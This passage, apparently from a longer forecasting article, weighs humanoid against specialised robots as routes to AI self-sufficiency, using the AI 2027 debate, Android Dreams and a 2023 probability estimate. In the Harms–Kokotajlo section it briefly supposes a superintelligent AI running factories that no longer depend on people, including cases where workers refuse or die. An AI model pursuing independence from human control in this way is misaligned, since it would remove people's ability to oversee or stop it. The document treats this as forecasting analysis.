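AI might also reach self-sufficiency without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. If AI took this route, the choice between humanoids and wheeled arms would hardly matter, except perhaps in the laboratory. Cotra's 10-year forecast includes this possibility, so it isn't purely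 about robots.

### The argument over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario written as a month-by-month history of the future, raises the question of robot shape more directly. In the scenario, AI systems are much better than the best people at every mental task by December 2027. An AI with those abilities could help design the robots it needed, so the scenario largely removes poor control as an obstacle.

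In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the AI 2027 scenario put too much emphasis on humanoids. He expected a superintelligent AI to build other kinds of body, because the world already has billions of human-shaped workers who can follow instructions. He suggested small bodies with long arms, or four-legged robots with wheels for feet, and doubted that humanoids would be anywhere near the most common type.

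Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, conceded in the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the scenario, which also includes machine tools and driverless vehicles, should have emphasised humanoids less. He still expected humanoids to matter, because they could switch between many tasks and look after themselves without another machine to move them around. If factories could mass-produce only a few designs at first, he would probably choose humanoids and add more specialised robots later.

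The two positions are fairly compatible, because Harms was mainly predicting which robots would become most common, while Kokotajlo was defending an early choice under pressure. Kokotajlo's argument depends on new production lines being slow and expensive to set up. If a superintelligent AI could design ten robots and reorganise ten factories almost as easily as one, flexibility would matter much less.

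Harms's point about existing workers also applies mainly while people are willing to help. While they are, an AI could use its factories only for machines that do what people can't, such as very strong arms. A humanoid would become more valuable if those workers refused or died, because it could take over their tools and workstations.

Another commenter proposed a test that doesn't depend on shape. Suppose 500 humanoids can produce one new humanoid per unit of time, including everything they need from mines and factories. The group can sustain itself if it makes more than 500 replacements before the original robots wear out:

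robots made per day × working life in days > number of robots in the group

If 500 humanoids together make one robot a day, each has to last more than 500 days for their number to grow. If 200 crab-like robots for heavy work and 200 octopus-like ones for delicate work could together make one robot a day, the threshold would fall to 400 days. These numbers are invented for illustration. A better body could reduce the number of robots needed, speed up their work or last longer, and a human shape helps only if it does at least one of these.

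### Which robots come first?

Forecasters also disagree about the order in which different robot bodies will spread. *Android Dreams* (2025) uses invented companies to describe how robots might come to produce half of the world's GDP by 2045. The scenario is partly based on its author's experience at Tesla's Optimus project and DYNA.

| Forecast | First | Later |
|---|---|---|
| RethinkX | Humanoids, for about the next decade | Specialised bodies, once robots are common and AI is mature |
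| *Android Dreams* | Single-task robots, 2026–2030 | Humanoids trained for one job at a time, 2027–2032, then general-purpose humanoids, 2031–2045 |
| Brooks | "Humanoids" on wheels | Robots with varied arms and sensors, then many specialised forms, within about 15 years |

RethinkX puts humanoids first partly because a software update could let a robot that works in a factory one day work in a kitchen the next. It also thinks people will find a human-shaped robot less unsettling to work beside than a crab-like one. Both arguments assume that the software is good enough for a robot to change jobs easily. Until it is, a cheaper machine that does one job well has an advantage.

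In *Android Dreams*, single-task robots start by sorting parcels and folding cloth at 80% of human performance. The leading company has more than 100,000 robots at work by 2030, but each new kind of job takes months of data collection and adjustment. Humanoids cost about four times as much, so they are worth buying only for harder work such as farming and construction. Cheap arms keep packing boxes even after general-purpose humanoids arrive.

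So far, DYNA's towel folders and Amazon's stowing robots have done far more paid work than humanoids, which fits the start of this order better than it fits RethinkX's. The scenario's next step, in which humanoids gain the advantage, is more doubtful because it assumes that wheeled robots with grippers learn poorly from human video. Physical Intelligence's results with grippers call that assumption into question.

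Brooks would reject the last stage of *Android Dreams*, in which a single general body takes over, because his own sequence has no such stage. If he is right, people could still be doing the jobs that are hardest to automate long after robots of many shapes have become common.

Whether general-purpose or single-task robots come first affects how much time would separate large economic change from self-sufficiency. If general-purpose humanoids came first, the same machine might learn common and rare jobs at about the same time, so the last 1% of jobs would be automated soon after the other 99%. If single-task robots came first, output could rise enormously while people still did the work that no machine covered. *Android Dreams* forecasts both stages, with general-purpose robots appearing several years after the first single-task ones. Even its forecast for 2045 doesn't imply self-sufficiency,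 because robots could produce half of GDP while every factory still needed a few people.

### An estimate from 2023

A forecast can also treat the robot body as one step in a longer calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed necessary steps in software, hardware and society, and estimated the probability of each if the earlier ones had succeeded. These probabilities ranged from 16% to 95%, and multiplying them gave 0.4%.

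One of the steps was the arrival of cheap, capable robots. To see how much it matters, suppose that success at this step were certain and nothing else changed. Its probability would become 1, so

new estimate = 0.4% ÷ old probability of the robot step

| Old probability of the robot step | Estimate with robots certain |
|---|---|
| 95%, the highest used for any step | 0.42% |
| 60%, for illustration | 0.67% |
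| 16%, the lowest used for any step | 2.5% |

Perfect robots would therefore raise the estimate to 2.5% at most. By this calculation, someone who thought the chance was 50% would have to disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mainly about other things, such as software or the cost of computing. Disagreement about legs or hands would explain even less of the gap between the two estimates, because the robot step also covered cost and production.

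The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It predates Physical Intelligence's household tests, Amazon's results with its stowing robot and GPT-6 Astra, so its software probabilities in particular need revising. The estimate also uses a different threshold from Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which doesn't have to match human costs but does have to keep itself going without people.

Treating robots as a separate step also hides that their chance of being good enough depends on how good the AI is. A very capable AI might do useful work with today's awkward bodies by planning around their weaknesses or redesigning the equipment they use, while a weaker AI might need a body much better than a person's to do the same job. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about either AI or robots should therefore usually become more optimistic about the other.
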